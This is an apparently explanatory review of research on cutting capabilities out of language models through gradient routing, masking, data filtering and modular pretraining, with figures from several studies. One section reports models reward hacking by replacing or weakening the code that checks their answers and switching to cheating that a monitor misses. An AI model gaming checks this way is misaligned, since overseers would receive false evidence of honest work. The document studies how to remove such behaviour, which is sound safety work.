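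Making recovery harder can also help when the weights are public. Anyone who has the missing facts can teach them to a model that never knew them, so removal can at most make recovery as hard as learning the facts for the first time. An unlearned model should therefore be compared with one trained without the unwanted data. In the test on invented authors, the pruned model came much closer to this standard than the model treated with RMU, though it still recovered more than a model trained without the data. For a dangerous capability, slower relearning may deter someone with little money or expertise, but not a well-funded group with suitable training data.

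Even when the weights are private, the developer's own later training can undo a block. Orgad's pruned models regained some harmful output after training on harmless instructions, and Boglioni's models leaked forgotten addresses after training on other people's data. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports that extraction strength for forgotten facts rose from 0.105 to 0.412 when a smaller Llama model treated with RMU was trained only on facts it was meant to keep.

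## Training a model so that a capability can be cut out

In an ordinary trained model, a capability may reach the output by several routes, and a developer who wants to remove it has to find them all. A developer who controls training can instead choose in advance which weights will learn the capability, then delete those weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this in *Gradient Routing*.

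### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. The training algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing multiplies some gradients by a number that depends on the example. Multiplying by 1 leaves the weight's update unchanged, and multiplying by 0 prevents that example from changing the weight.

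Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict the fifth of the stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. They added extra neurons to some MLP layers and trained the model from scratch. On selected words in the woodland stories, they made the original parts of those layers learn more slowly, or in reverse, so that the extra neurons would do most of the learning. They then deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

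Routing is more useful when some labels are missing, because a developer who can label every woodland story could leave those stories out of training. When Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the woodland stories, routing removed more of the ability than training a new model without the labelled ones did. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew as they routed more text.

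### Why unlabelled examples might go to the same place

Cloud and colleagues attribute this result to an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled examples creates useful features in the set-aside part of the model. Those features also help predict unlabelled examples of the same kind, so the model makes smaller errors on them. Because errors drive learning, the rest of the model learns less from those examples.

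A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the correct output on a certain kind of text is 1, and the model's output is f + r, where f comes from the set-aside part and r from the rest of the model. Both start at 0. Labelled examples update only f, while unlabelled examples update both f and r. Each update adds a small fraction of the remaining error, 1 − f − r. If half of the examples are labelled and the two kinds are mixed together, f grows twice as fast as r, so f ends at 2/3 and r at 1/3. Deleting the set-aside part then leaves an output of 1/3. If the developer had instead discarded the labelled half and trained r alone on the unlabelled half, r would have reached 1 with enough examples. Absorption is stronger if the labelled examples come first. If they bring f to 0.9, the unlabelled examples raise r to only 0.05, because f and r split the remaining error equally.

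Absorption would reduce the degeneracy that develops during training, because a model learns a second route to the same output only while it still has errors to correct.

In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Other words also became associated with that number, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although nobody had routed them. An older design provides indirect support. It handles the labelled stories in a separate module, which is inactive on unlabelled stories and so can't reduce the errors on them. Deleting that module removed the woodland ability only when every woodland story had a label.

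### Removing biology from a small model

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. In each layer they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They labelled the biology articles as biology and a random tenth of the others as not biology, and left the rest unlabelled.

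The table gives an invented example of how each kind of article affects two weights, one in the set-aside part and one elsewhere. Both weights start at 1, and ordinary training would add 0.02 to the first and 0.01 to the second.

| Article | Set-aside weight | Other weight |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Unlabelled | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Treated as not biology | 1.00 | 1.01 |

On a biology article, the model predicts using all its weights, but training updates only the set-aside weights. On an article treated as not biology, the model predicts with the set-aside weights at zero, so they don't affect the loss and aren't updated.

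That last step also prepares the model for the ablation, because the other components receive zeros from the set-aside part throughout training. In an experiment without this preparation, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a small set of neurons in a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general text, so the ablation wasn't specific at first. After 32 steps of repair on general text and a little retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology texts, but only 0.03 above on general text.

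Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two data filters. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, and the broad filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The percentages show how much less training an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well, so a high figure means poor performance.

| Measure | Masking | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
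|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history | 5% | −10% | −15% |
| Biology text needed to relearn | 92 million tokens | 85 million | 92 million |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it also reduced the model's general ability somewhat. The filtered models improved on general subjects because the training saved by filtering was used on additional text about those subjects. Masking harmed performance on subjects close to biology much more than the narrow filter did, but less than the broad filter did.

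Relearning biology took about as much text after masking as after filtering. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million tokens. The masked model took about as long to relearn biology as a narrowly filtered model that Shilov and colleagues had stopped training early to match it in general knowledge, so weaker general ability wasn't the only reason it relearned slowly. But the masked model relearned faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the biology only superficially.

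To study missing labels, the researchers trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. In a 64-million-parameter model, they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the ablation, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. That share stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. A filter that missed the unlabelled text would have let the model learn from all of it. Masking had a drawback here too, because with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model was only about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through its training.

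Shilov and colleagues also measured how strongly unlabelled text would change each part of the model. Spanish changed the set-aside weights much more than English did, as expected under absorption, but both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts. The low leakage is therefore better evidence than these measurements that little Spanish knowledge ended up outside the set-aside weights.

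### Leaving the data out of a larger model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering as a way to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of much larger models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

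Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training. The models, texts and tests differed from Shilov's, so this doesn't show that the filter is more durable than Shilov's masking. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much text rather than too little, so their results are less informative about what happens when a filter misses documents.

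The case for routing depends heavily on how much harm those missed documents do. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents to keep medical knowledge out of a model. For the same loss of medical ability, this harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents did. In their largest models, filtering meant that learning about medicine took 7,000 times as much compute. They also found that filtering can withstand labelling errors if the model gets enough training. Shilov and colleagues filtered whole articles, so their results don't show that masking would beat token-level filtering.

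### Several removable modules in one model

Another drawback of filtering is that a developer who wants to offer different capabilities to different users has to train a separate model for each version. A virology laboratory, for example, might need knowledge that the public version should lack. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used routing to produce all the versions in one training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

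The researchers added a small module to every MLP layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, a virology text activates and updates the virology module. In the main experiments, the text also updates the shared weights, but only half of the time. Deleting a module removes most of what the model learned specifically about that subject.

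Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, the results closely matched those of filtering, and producing five versions took a fifth as much training compute. Both methods removed capabilities more effectively in larger models. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which can also be learned from other texts, while larger models learn more that is specific to a subject. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, so the trend is less certain there.

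When half of the labels were hidden from a 400-million-parameter model, routing clearly beat filtering. After the ablation, the routed model predicted the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. On everything else, the figures were 96% for routing and 99% for filtering. With complete labels, a simpler method worked about as well as routing. It trains the model without the four subjects, freezes it, and then teaches each subject to a small add-on.

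Stronger isolation made the model somewhat worse at other things. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on stories and varied how often labelled text could update the shared weights. When it could never update them, the model without the modules predicted the removed categories as well as an ordinary model 69% of the way through its training. This rose to 89% when labelled text could always update the shared weights, while performance on the remaining stories rose from 90% to 97%. They also found that if some module was always active on ordinary text, the shared weights came to depend on the modules, and deleting them did considerable harm.

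A module for trusted users also has to learn its subject well. Shilov's main version did not, because even before the ablation an ordinary model could have matched it on biology with 85% less training. For a looser version, that figure was 30% before the ablation and 88% after it, so the ablation still weakened the model's biology.

### Unforeseen capabilities and harmless ingredients

Routing only works for capabilities that a developer has named before the model learns them. Developers can already name some that worry them, such as virology and hacking. The labels can also be narrow, as the California experiment showed, and one model can have many modules. Roland and colleagues' story model kept up to 20 categories separate, although the separation weakened slightly as the number grew. If a dangerous capability is discovered only after training, the developer has to train again or use ablation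 or unlearning, which are less reliable.

A model may also reconstruct dangerous knowledge from harmless parts. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology could teach a model enough to help with biological weapons, but filtering it all out would make the model useless for biology. They hope that routing can isolate a smaller set of abilities, but accept that removing one ability may unavoidably damage others that overlap with it. Shilov's experiment is consistent with this, since masking also harmed the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

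Deletion also can't stop users from putting the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous text, largely prevented this. No combination of defences withstood both retraining and such a passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if the user could have found and read the same text without it. This is reasonable for a single fact, but less convincing for a model that can combine hundreds of documents into a working plan.

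### Dispositions without clean examples

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for dispositions such as toxicity. Deceit is especially difficult because nobody has a complete set of labelled examples. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used only partial labels to test routing on reward hacking, the disposition to earn a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

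Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model submitted its answer and the code that checked it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by deleting one of the check's rules, or by substituting an easier puzzle. A monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. They gave the model two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to delete. Detected cheating updated only the set to be deleted, while all other answers updated both. They also trained the set to be kept on separate programming problems, with the other set switched off.

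| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.7% |
| Trained with a penalty for detected cheating | about 26% |
| Trained without routing, one set deleted | about 22% |
| Trained with routing, one set deleted | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the kind of cheating the monitor could detect, but the model learned to cheat by deleting the rule instead. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the model no longer cheated. With routing, detected cheating still earned the full reward during training, so the model gained nothing by switching to another kind, and the other kinds never became common. After ablation, the model also solved more puzzles honestly than before training.

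There was little undetected cheating to absorb, so this success is not evidence of absorption. In exploratory experiments with smaller models, Ward and colleagues did not find the clear difference in update size that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and a fifth of those had labels. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, whereas a model trained only on honest records cheated on about 30%. This suggests that routing can suppress a disposition more strongly than leaving out the bad examples. But this was a single training run, and zero cases in 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Without the prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and routing had no clear advantage.

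Ward and colleagues describe several ways the method can fail. If the model cheats on every attempt, it never produces an honest answer to learn from. Useful skills can end up in the neurons that the developer deletes. Detected cheating may also have so little in common with undetected cheating that removing the first doesn't remove the second. A simpler method, which asks the model to cheat during training and drops the request afterwards, worked equally well when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating.

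The best argument that routing could work for deceit is that the labels don't have to be complete. A monitor still has to catch some deceit, and the deceit it catches has to resemble the deceit it misses. A hidden test can easily verify whether a model cheated on a puzzle, but no comparable test can verify whether it sincerely believes what it writes. Ward's monitors in the puzzle experiments were also simple rules, so the experiments don't show how well routing would work with the kind of monitor deceit would require.

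### Scale and later training

The largest model trained from scratch with routing had 5 billion parameters, and the largest fine-tuned with it had 32 billion, both far smaller than today's leading models. Leakage fell with size in Shilov's models and removal improved with size in Roland's, which is encouraging. But neither trend shows what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger, which might learn a subject from fewer missed examples.

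Roland and colleagues did not test whether their modules stay separate after developers train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Alignment training changed how separable harmful output was in Orgad's experiments, so it could strengthen or weaken the separation here too. A developer would have to delete the module and repeat the relearning test after each later stage of training.
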